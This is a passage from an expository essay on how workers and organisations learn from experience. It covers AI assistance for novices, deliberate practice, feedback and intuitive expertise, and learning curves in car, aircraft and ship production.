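Suppose a fully trained worker produces 100 units and a novice has to produce 20 to outperform AI, a ratio of 5. AI then makes no difference, because the expert would have started the novice at 37 units anyway. If AI improves until the novice has to produce 50, the ratio falls to 2, and in the simplified model the ten-year apprenticeship shrinks to about seven years. At 80 units, it would last little more than two. But if AI also doubled the output of trained workers to 200, the ratio at 50 units would be 4, and AI would no longer shorten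 the apprenticeship. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the two effects, a higher bar for novices and higher output from trained workers, are in a race.

This is a theory, and it doesn't predict which effect will be larger in a particular job. It also assumes that an apprentice can't credibly promise to pay for training later. If he could sign an enforceable contract to stay for several years, an employer might train him even if AI did all the work that apprentices used to start with.

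### An assistant that learned from the best agents

AI can also help novices learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that suggested replies for customer-support agents to use in chats with small businesses about technical problems. It used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 far weaker than current ones, so the results don't show what newer assistants can do.

The developer trained the model further on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. In effect, the model learned from demonstrations, so nobody had to ask the top performers what they were doing right. The assistant also offered links to technical documents, and agents could ignore any of its suggestions.

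Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom received the assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because places on the introductory course were limited, members of the same team started at different times. This let the researchers compare each agent's change in output with that of agents who didn't have the assistant yet. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

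On average, agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour in two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. Agents with more than a year in the job didn't solve problems any faster with it, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

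The assistant seems to have spread some of the best agents' habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between the most and least skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant, and most of the change was in how the less skilled agents wrote. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because changes in what customers asked about could have had a similar effect.

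Outages of the assistant gave the researchers a rough test of whether agents had learned anything or were just copying its suggestions. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they used to, while agents who had ignored most of its early suggestions showed no such improvement. However, outages were rare, and the researchers knew only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem. Chat times also fell further below their original level during outages (15 to 25 per cent) than when the assistant was working (10 to 15 per cent). Agents are unlikely to have done better without it, so the chats in the two periods probably differed in some other way.

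### How much a record can contain

From the chats, the model clearly learned something useful that the best agents had not written down as advice. It is less clear how much of this was tacit knowledge. Some of the gain probably came from agents finding documents faster and having replies ready to send. The assistant also improved the agents' English, especially in the Philippines, where most of them worked.

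Still, knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer is close to what Polanyi meant. The records were also unusually complete. Agents typed everything they said to customers, and the company kept it along with the customers' replies and often the result, so the records included the techniques top performers used in those conversations.

Few jobs leave such a full record. A tailor, for example, leaves only the finished trousers. The Moscow notebooks recorded the Q of a piece of sapphire, but the Glasgow physicists also needed someone at the apparatus making small changes. A video of a robotic operation captures much more than those notebooks did. The successful residents in Beane's study spent many hours with such recordings, but they still looked for practice in live operations.

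Even good records contain few examples of rare problems. The assistant shortened chats about the most common problems by only about 10 per cent, perhaps because even novices already knew how to handle them. It saved the most time, 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the model's training data. For the rarest problems the saving was 11 per cent, and when the model had too little data on a topic, the assistant offered no suggestion.

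Records like these also weaken the expert's position in Garicano and Rayo's bargain. Their expert controls how fast she shares her knowledge, but a support agent shares some in every chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training. They also found that top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this seemed to make their work slightly worse. If the best agents stop working out better answers of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. The researchers found no sign of such a decline during the study.

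## Deliberate practice and experience that does not teach

A model learns little about rare problems because few records of them exist. Workers also struggle to learn about them because they seldom get to practise on them. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people reach the highest levels of skill through deliberate practice, his term for exercises designed to improve performance, and that simply doing a job for years is much less effective.

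### The violinists of West Berlin

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer wrote in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993) that differences in people's ultimate performance "can largely be accounted for" by their past and current amounts of practice. They thought this was true even among elite performers, and that expert performance takes at least ten years of such practice. They were reluctant to give talent any important role, apart from physical traits such as height, though they allowed that temperament might make some people more willing to practise.

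Their main evidence came from a music academy in West Berlin. Professors there named violin students who might become international soloists, and ten took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly produced teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin.

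By age 18, the best violinists had practised for 7,410 hours on average, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras estimated an average of 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students.

People can't remember precisely how much they practised. When the students kept a diary for a week, they practised about five hours less than they had estimated, although all three groups overestimated by similar amounts. The diaries also showed that the best and the good violinists were currently practising the same amount, about 24 hours a week, compared with 9 for the future teachers. And the figures don't establish whether practice made the violinists better. A gifted child may practise more because it goes well, or because her parents and teachers encourage her.

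By the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, but they were still students, and nothing special happens when someone reaches that number. Malcolm Gladwell called it "the magic number of true expertise" in his bestseller *Outliers*, and the popular version of the research is that 10,000 hours of practice make an expert. Ericsson was partly responsible for the confusion. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) points out that he and his co-authors wrote in a business magazine that even the most gifted people need ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions. That is a minimum for winners, and it does not mean that everyone who trains that much will succeed.

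People vary widely in how much they practice before reaching the same level of skill. At a chess club in Buenos Aires, players who had reached master level reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. How people spend those hours also matters. Most full-time employees work 10,000 hours within about six years, but few of them are among the best in the world at their jobs.

### Why ordinary work is poor practice

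Ericsson and colleagues list the conditions for effective practice. The learner has to concentrate and want to improve. The task has to suit what she already knows. She needs immediate feedback she can act on, and she has to repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors, chooses exercises to correct them and decides when she is ready for something harder. This kind of practice is tiring. The two better groups of violinists averaged only three and a half hours of it a day, in sessions of about 80 minutes, and they napped more than the violinists training to be teachers.

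Work rarely meets these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can work on that weakness several hundred times.

The same is true in an office. A claims processor may see an odd combination of surgical bills only twice a year. She has a quota to meet, so she does what seemed to work last time. If that was wrong, she may hear about it days later or never. A trainer could instead pull thirty such claims from the files, whose correct answers are known, and have her process them one at a time. He would tell her at once what she got wrong and return to the kinds of claim she had missed. Within a day or two she would have handled as many of these claims as she would normally see in fifteen years. But she would process no new claims during that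 time, which is one reason employers seldom arrange such exercises.

Work also discourages people from trying new methods, because mistakes can be expensive and deadlines have to be met. Ericsson and colleagues mention highly experienced software users who get by with a small set of commands and never learn the more efficient ones. Avoiding an unfamiliar command makes sense on any given day, but people who always do so will be no faster after ten years.

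Chess players can practise without a teacher by taking a published game between masters, choosing the next move themselves, and then checking what the master played. This gives them feedback within minutes. If the moves differ, they study the position until they work out why.

Repetition is not enough if the method is bad. In experiments on memory for random digits, one participant who only rehearsed the numbers hardly improved. Another, a college student, found a better way to store and retrieve them. As Hambrick and colleagues recount, he went from recalling 7 digits to recalling 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

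### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the theory by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They counted as practice any structured activity designed to improve performance, and calculated how much of the variation in performance was associated with the amount of practice. Their 2018 *Corrigendum* corrected errors in the original figures. The numbers of results and participants below come from the original article.

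| Field | Variation explained, original | Variation explained, corrected | Results | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sport | 18% | 20% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 | 321 |

If practice and performance both follow bell curves, and practice explains 24 per cent of the variation in performance, the more practised of two people in the same field will be the better performer about two times in three. If practice explains only 1 per cent, this will be true 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

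The figure for professions matters most for learning on the job, but it is also the least reliable. It comes from only seven results covering 321 people, and the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The result also depended on how researchers measured practice. In the original analysis, practice explained 20 per cent of the variation when people recalled their hours in an interview, but only 5 per cent when they or a computer kept a log. Successful people may overestimate how much they practised. But a log might cover only a short part of someone's career, which would make the connection look weaker.

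Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violinist study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for 8,224 hours on average, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The gap between the top two groups was small enough to be chance, but it did not support the idea that the best had practised most.

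Practice explained 26 per cent of the variation in Cleveland. Macnamara and Maitra contrast this with 48 per cent in Berlin, but that figure comes from combining the two better groups and comparing them with the future teachers. A rough calculation from the test statistics in the 1993 article gives about 38 per cent for all three groups. With so few students, the true figure for Cleveland could be anywhere from 3 to 44 per cent, so the two studies' results may be consistent on the overall importance of practice, but they differ on whether it separates the best students from the good ones.

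### What Ericsson replied

Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, objected that his critics defined the concept far too broadly. Their analysis included lecture attendance and students' private study, which need not involve exercises set by a teacher or immediate feedback. He had rejected 87 of the 88 studies on such grounds in an earlier commentary. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* similarly argues that many of the measures ignored whether the practice was tailored to the individual.

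Ericsson was right that an hour in a lecture hall is not an hour of deliberate practice, and including such hours may well have lowered the figure for education. But he also rejected several of his own studies, some of which he had previously cited as evidence for his theory. His definition of deliberate practice also shifted, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing performers to design it themselves. The Berlin study had simply measured solitary practice. When Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about teacher-designed practice, it explained 23 per cent of the variation, slightly less than solitary practice did.

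Miller and colleagues applied a different standard in a 2018 reanalysis and accepted 70 of the 88 studies as deliberate practice. *More confusion about deliberate practice* (Hambrick and Macnamara, 2024) reports that the 18 excluded studies were all about education, where the connection between practice and performance was weaker than average.

Even Hambrick and colleagues call it uncontroversial that training can improve a person's performance enormously. They disagree with Ericsson about why some people end up better than others. If one person needs 3,000 hours to reach a certain level and another needs 9,000, both owe their skill to practice, but the difference in their hours doesn't predict who is better. The claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between people therefore looks wrong, at least on the broader definition of practice. The conditions for good practice remain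 plausible, though nobody has tested them properly in ordinary jobs.

### Regular surroundings and adequate feedback

A trainer with a file of old claims can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In many jobs nobody can do this in time to help, so even a conscientious worker may learn nothing or learn the wrong thing.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when experienced people's intuitions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe this as part of a wider consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

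For both of them, a skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. The expert notices something about a situation, and this brings to mind what she learned from earlier ones. That can work only if two conditions hold:

- The surroundings are regular enough that what she notices is a reliable guide to what will happen.
- She has had an adequate opportunity to learn these regularities, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and clear.

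Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses could learn from experience because the babies showed early signs of infection and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to recognize them.

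An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her decisions still improve her chances. Feedback doesn't help, however, when there is nothing to learn. Kahneman and Klein think that public information is practically useless for predicting an individual share price, because the price would already reflect anything useful. They say much the same of long-term political forecasts, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

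Jovanovic and Nyarko's ideal learner can cope with noise if she has enough repetitions, because she always finds out what she should have done. Learners don't always get this feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading.

His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined their tongues with his fingers, and his predictions were usually right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and some of them died. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

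Feedback can also mislead when people see the results of only some of their decisions. Suppose a recruiter hires 20 of 100 applicants and 14 turn out well. She may think she is a good judge of applicants because she was right 70 per cent of the time. But if 56 of the 80 people she turned away would also have done well, choosing at random would have worked just as well on average. She never sees those 80 people at work, so even after twenty years and hundreds of successful hires, she still won't know whether her interviews are any use.

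A 1992 review by James Shanteau lists personnel selectors among the occupations with poor expert performance, along with stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and college admissions officers. His list of good performers includes livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone with long experience is an expert without specifying the task.

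Experts often can't tell whether their own judgment is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The feedback was accurate, but it covered only the results of the procedure as a whole, so he couldn't learn from it what to look for instead.

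People sometimes fail to learn from experience even when there is something to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between professional judgement and statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 and the professionals in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they could detect weak patterns and apply them consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, strong patterns if they get enough experience and rapid feedback.

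### Doctors and psychotherapists

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations and found that doctors who had been in practice longer usually did worse. Yet medicine ought to be a good place to learn from experience, because diseases follow patterns and doctors see thousands of patients. In 32 of the evaluations (52 per cent), the more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Performance simply rose with experience in only two evaluations, and in one of those it rose on only some measures.

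Weak feedback could be part of the reason. A family doctor who prescribes an outdated drug will often see the patient recover anyway. A patient who doesn't recover may go to another doctor or live with the symptoms, and either way the first doctor doesn't learn that a newer drug would have worked better.

Another explanation may be more important. Most of the evaluations tested what doctors knew or whether they followed current recommendations, and those recommendations change. Suppose a new graduate scores 90 on a test with 100 questions. Each year the correct answers to three questions change, and a busy doctor notices only one of the changes. After ten years she scores about 70, even though she has learned something every year and forgotten nothing. A younger colleague scores higher because his training is more recent. In that case, she hasn't become worse through experience, but she also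 hasn't learned from it that the standard changed.

The evaluations also mostly compared different doctors instead of following the same doctors over time, and some used age in place of years in practice. They can't cleanly separate the effects of experience, ageing and the year in which a doctor trained. Senior doctors may also treat sicker patients, which would raise their patients' death rates but can't explain a doctor's low score on a knowledge test.

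In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different people by following the same 170 therapists for an average of 4.7 years. They measured how much 6,591 patients improved during treatment. On average, the therapists' results got very slightly worse with experience, whether measured in years or in patients seen. The decline is too small to worry a patient choosing a therapist, but the lack of improvement is striking because almost anyone would expect therapists to get better over several years of full-time work.

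The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, including how ill the patients were at the start. The researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, so other differences between patients may still explain some of the decline. Some therapists did improve, even though the average fell.

As therapists gained experience, however, fewer of their patients broke off treatment early. This fits the idea that people learn from what they can see. A therapist knows when a patient fails to turn up, but it is much harder to know whether a patient who keeps coming would have recovered faster with a different approach. Kahneman and Klein similarly note that psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. The better retention may also have hidden some learning. If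 experienced therapists keep difficult patients who would once have left, those patients could pull down the average outcome.

This evidence doesn't prove that poor feedback caused the lack of improvement, because neither study compared similar professionals whose feedback differed in quality. The angioplasty results at least show that doctors can learn from medical work. Those doctors were learning a new technique, and they usually found out whether it had worked before the patient left the hospital.

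### Forecasters, and what years on the job measure

Learning from experience is easier for weather forecasters. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth, who describes the meteorologist as well placed to develop accurate intuitions. She knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current information. If she predicts rain for tomorrow, she will know by tomorrow night whether she was right, and then she can try again.

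Weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rainfall than at predicting hail. They have fewer hailstorms to learn from, but hail may also be harder to predict however much practice they get, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It also doesn't show how much an individual forecaster improves from one year to the next.

The evidence suggests that time on the job is a poor measure of learning unless the worker finds out what went wrong. This would help explain why Quiñones and colleagues found that the number of times someone had done a task predicted performance better than years on the job did. But a count of tasks can also mislead. The recruiter has done hundreds of interviews with almost no useful correction. A more informative measure would be how often a worker discovers her mistakes, how soon, and whether she can tell what she should have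 done.

In a handbook chapter, Ericsson suggested that people who do routine work competently may not improve unless they deliberately try to change how they do it. Even experienced workers can have a lot of room to improve. A 1993 article by Ericsson and colleagues cites an old study of typesetters who had been setting type for around ten years when their employer introduced a bonus for higher output. Over the next 20 weeks, their performance gradually rose by between 58 and 97 per cent. Part of that gain must have come from extra effort, but a gain from effort alone would probably have appeared in the first week.

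## What organisations learn and where the knowledge is kept

The typesetters who responded to a bonus improved as individuals. A factory can also keep improving while its workers come and go, which suggests that some of the knowledge is outside their heads.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of building an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply at first and then more slowly. On logarithmic scales the curve became a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

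cost = a · N^(−b)

N is cumulative output, the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. The formula is now known as Wright's law. It is the power law of individual practice applied to a whole company, but without a floor.

When output doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 per cent learning curve", for which b is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the hundredth about 23,000.

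| b | Fall per doubling of output | Fall per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |

Wright thought workers' learning was only one reason costs fell. Mishina quotes his list of causes in *Learning by New Experiences*. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes disrupt them. The company spreads machine set-up time over more units. As tools and standard methods improve, it can also use less-skilled workers. In that last case, costs fall because workers need to know less, which is almost the opposite of individual learning.

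### A year at a car plant

Researchers who followed Wright mostly had only totals, such as units made and hours spent. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses much finer records from an assembly plant of an unnamed large carmaker. Over one production year, the plant's computers tracked about 190,000 cars through several hundred operations each and logged the defects. The study also uses attendance records and warranty claims.

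The plant was in many ways starting again, because the company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams. Its equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, so new machines can't explain the improvement.

In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Levitt and colleagues put the eight-week fall at more than 80 per cent in one part of their paper and at 70 per cent in another. Their fitted curve has an exponent, b, of about 0.3, so defects fall by about 19 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output and halve with each tenfold rise. Cumulative output rose a hundredfold in those eight weeks, so the curve implies a fall of 75 per cent.

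Inspectors examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, and the fault scores they gave also fell by about 70 per cent in the first eight to ten weeks, so workers had not simply stopped reporting problems. The most serious faults declined fastest. Improvement followed the number of cars made, and time alone brought no further gain.

A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent one week watching the first shift at the stations they would take over. They started with a defect rate slightly below the first shift's current level, and over the year they averaged 5 to 10 per cent fewer defects. They should have started with far more defects if the first shift's progress had come entirely from its workers' own knowledge and skill. Syverson told Chicago Booth that the second-shift workers were probably less experienced, because most senior workers choose the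 first shift.

Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers did not hold most of the knowledge. Two other findings supported this. A 10 per cent rise in absences was associated with only about a 1.5 per cent rise in defects. The same stations also tended to have problems on both shifts, although different people worked at them. In a typical week, nearly two-thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second.

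These two findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Team members rotated through one another's tasks, so an absent worker's colleagues usually knew his job. A station may perform badly on both shifts because the task is awkward or the parts are faulty, so the shared problem is little evidence of where the plant keeps its solutions.

The second shift is better evidence, though Levitt and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out that its workers picked up a lot in their week of watching. But the first shift had needed nearly two months to get that far, and the second shift was slightly better than the first, which even perfect copying wouldn't explain. Beane's surgical residents also learned little about robotic surgery by watching, although an assembly task is much simpler.

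### From the whiteboard into the assembly line

Workers noticed many of the problems. When a team had a problem with an operation, someone wrote it on the team's whiteboard. About every two weeks managers came round, and together they decided which problems to fix and how. They might move the tools at a workstation or change the order of operations.

Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes two fixes from the plant. In one case, two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly. Workers and auditors traced the problem to a moulded part that varied in shape, and the plant fixed it by slightly changing the plastic. In the other, workers sometimes bolted an interior part too loosely. The plant changed their procedure and had other workers check the bolt.

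A second-shift worker benefits from the better plastic even if she has never heard of the problem. This would explain how workers could be essential to the learning without keeping most of the resulting knowledge. The published version, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), reaches this conclusion and calls workers a "learning conduit".

Much of the knowledge was specific to one product. The plant introduced a second model 17 weeks after the first, and a third 13 weeks after that. All three shared a platform, but each new model began with many more defects than the cars already in production. While the third was starting up, defects on the first, the model most similar to it, rose by almost 30 per cent. Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving the new model's problems drew resources away from the first.

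The plant must have improved by preventing original mistakes, because it got no better at stopping one mistake from causing others. A defect on one car led, on average, to about a tenth of a defect on the next, perhaps because a worker who stopped to repair it had less time for the car behind. This effect was about the same size at the end of the year as at the start.

Clancy also describes a theoretical model of why this kind of tinkering might produce something like Wright's law. In the model, production consists of many small processes. The company changes one at random and keeps the change if overall productivity rises. At first, many changes help. Later, most of the processes are already good, and changing a bad one tends to upset several good ones that interact with it, so improvements become rare. Output per period is constant in the model, so this pattern doesn't depend on the company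 growing.

### What a company can forget

Lockheed apparently lost knowledge during layoffs and a slow year, which should not happen if all the knowledge is in equipment and procedures. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) analysed the labour hours for nearly all of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that the company built between 1970 and 1984. Hours for the first 112 closely followed Wright's law, falling by about 30 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, until an aircraft took about a sixth as many hours as the first one. Hours then rose again, even though cumulative output kept growing.

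Airlines' orders were erratic, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. A manufacturer that lays people off when orders fall often can't get the same workers back. Lockheed's union contract added to the disruption by requiring the company to fill vacancies from within whenever possible, even if this meant retraining someone. That person's old job then needed filling too, so a single opening could affect as many as ten positions. In layoffs, senior workers could "bump" junior ones out of their jobs.

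Benkard replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that wears away:

E_t = δ·E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

E_t is the company's experience in month t, q_(t−1) is the number of aircraft it built in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. He estimated δ at 0.96, so a company that built nothing for a year would keep about 61 per cent of its experience.

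Suppose a company builds two aircraft a month for many years. With δ at 0.96, its experience levels off at 50 aircraft, where it loses two aircraft's worth each month and gains two. If production drops to one aircraft every two months, its experience falls to about 35 after a year and eventually to 12.5. With Benkard's exponent of 0.63, each aircraft would need about 24 per cent more labour after one year and eventually about 2.4 times as much. Under Wright's law, the labour needed per aircraft would have kept falling, but more slowly.

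Part of the increase at Lockheed came from a new model with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that experience building one model was worth about 70 per cent as much when building the other, so the first of the new aircraft needed about 25 per cent more labour than an old one would have. Wright's law alone left about 45 per cent of the variation in hours unexplained. Including forgetting and the new model reduced that to about 7 per cent. Another explanation, that building two models at once is inefficient, fitted the data almost as well overall but did not match the timing of the increase.

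Benkard could not separate fading skills from departures or from people moving to unfamiliar jobs, so the "forgetting" he found may not mean that any individual forgot anything. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, developed a way to separate staff turnover from the decay of individual skills and applied it to ambulance companies. They found that skill decay was a sizeable part of the forgetting there.

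Estimates of forgetting can also be badly wrong. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. According to Mishina, their estimate implied that only 3.2 per cent of the yards' knowledge survived after a year, a loss of about a quarter every month. They found that labour turnover contributed little to this loss. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used data from the original records and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. He estimated much lower rates of forgetting and concluded that the true rate could well be zero.

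### Why the car plant and Lockheed differed

Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant also lost experience, at 3 to 7 per cent a week, which is faster than Benkard found at Lockheed. But allowing for forgetting hardly improved their model. Forgetting flattens the learning curve, but so does running out of easy problems to fix, so the estimate could reflect either. The factories differ more clearly in the effect of new workers, who did little harm at the car plant and apparently a lot at Lockheed.

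One possible reason is how often workers repeat a task. A shift at the car plant could build 400 to 500 cars a day, so a newcomer got a lot of practice in her first week. At an aircraft factory, people may work on a single assembly for up to four weeks, so they need much longer to learn the job and have more time to forget it.

The car plant kept changing its procedures in response to problems, while Lockheed made few significant changes once production was under way. Industry executives told Benkard that disruptions, even those meant to improve efficiency, could set productivity back by upsetting workers' routines. A company that keeps its methods fixed leaves more of the learning to the people who use them.

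The staff changes were different too. The car plant added a second shift and kept the first, along with the managers who had worked through the first shift's whiteboards. Lockheed laid off and reshuffled workers. Nobody knows how the car plant would have done if the whole first shift had quit in week seven.

### Investment, scale and the direction of cause

A falling cost curve does not prove that anyone has learned from experience. Clancy gives an example in which costs fall by 20 per cent every two years solely because of outside research, and each fall in price doubles demand. Cumulative output then also doubles every two years, so the result looks exactly like a 20 per cent learning curve.

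Wartime production avoids part of this problem, because governments ordered weapons and ships for military reasons rather than because they had become cheaper. But factories also got new equipment during the war. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes how 16 American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years, doing much of the construction away from the berths where the ships were assembled. Economists had long used these yards as a standard example of learning by doing.

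The 1997 version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used previously unavailable records to examine Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker and the amount of equipment both rose, while quality fell, as measured by the risk of fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. The published article, Thompson (2001), is more moderate. Its estimates of learning depend heavily on whether they account for investment, and it attributes only part of the productivity gain to lower quality. Learning could still explain some of the gain, but less than the headline curve suggests.

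Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. The average aircraft took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. On a simple learning curve, the hours per aircraft fell by 28 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Investment is a poor explanation for the fall, because 96 per cent of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. The plant was designed to build 75 aircraft a month, and in March 1944 it delivered 362.

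Economies of scale would make a bigger operation cheaper per unit of output, for example because it can divide the work more finely. Mishina argues that the cause mainly ran the other way, and that the plant produced more because it had become more efficient. But in his own statistical model the rate of output still has a substantial effect, so scale is part of the explanation.

Growing skill among the workers also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Many of the original craftsmen joined the armed forces or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. But Mishina may dismiss the workers' learning too quickly. By the time output peaked, many of them had worked there for a year or two, which would have been long enough to become skilled if they learned as fast as Weiss's telephone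 assemblers, who stopped improving after about six months. Individual learning could explain some of the early gains, but a workforce with such high turnover seems unlikely to have become steadily more skilled for three years.

Mishina found that the main change was in how the plant organised its work. The plant divided the aircraft into more and more sub-assemblies, so more people could work at once without getting in one another's way. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. Drawings, templates and clearer procedures reduced the number of parts that didn't fit. This mattered because assembly took about 80 per cent of the labour, and a substantial part of that was rework.

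All this took a lot of planning. The production planning and control staff grew from 200 people in 1939 to 2,960 in 1945, though the later figure includes people working on another bomber. Their hours don't count as direct labour, so the fall in direct hours per aircraft somewhat overstates the labour saved. The planners also seem to have done some of the learning. A new worker could do a small, well-defined job because someone in an office had worked out which parts she needed and when.

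In Mishina's model, the plant's highest monthly output to date predicted labour hours better than cumulative output did. He calls this "learning by stretching" and argues that managers learned when they had to redesign the system to reach a new level of production, but learned little from more repetition at the old level. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from 40 months at one plant. Labour hours rose again when Boeing cut production in late 1944, but Boeing was also switching the plant to a different bomber then, so the rise has several possible explanations.

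The criticisms weaken Wright's law as a measure of learning, but much of the improvement is real. At the car plant, defects fell steeply with no significant change in equipment. At Horndal, a Swedish steelworks that had almost no new investment for 15 years, output per hour rose by about 2 per cent a year, or roughly a third in total.

Clancy also reports a 2020 analysis of American war production by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, who separated the effect of experience from that of time. Experience accounted for 67 per cent of the fall in labour hours and 40 per cent of the fall in unit costs. These figures could still include the effect of investment that grew along with production, as Thompson found at the shipyards, so they are better read as the combined effect of producing more goods than as a measure of what workers or managers learned.

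### Heads, procedures, equipment and relations

These factories kept what they had learned in several places, and what threatens the knowledge depends on where it is.

Workers can use the knowledge in their heads at once and adapt it to an unusual case. Some of it, such as a cyclist's balance, can't be stored anywhere else. But the knowledge leaves with the worker, as Lockheed's layoffs seem to have shown, and a replacement has to learn it.

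A written procedure can outlast its author, and any number of people can use it. Boeing's drawings let inexperienced workers do jobs that had once needed craftsmen. But someone still has to read a procedure, understand when it applies and notice when it has gone out of date. The notes an AI agent keeps outside its weights have the same strengths and weaknesses.

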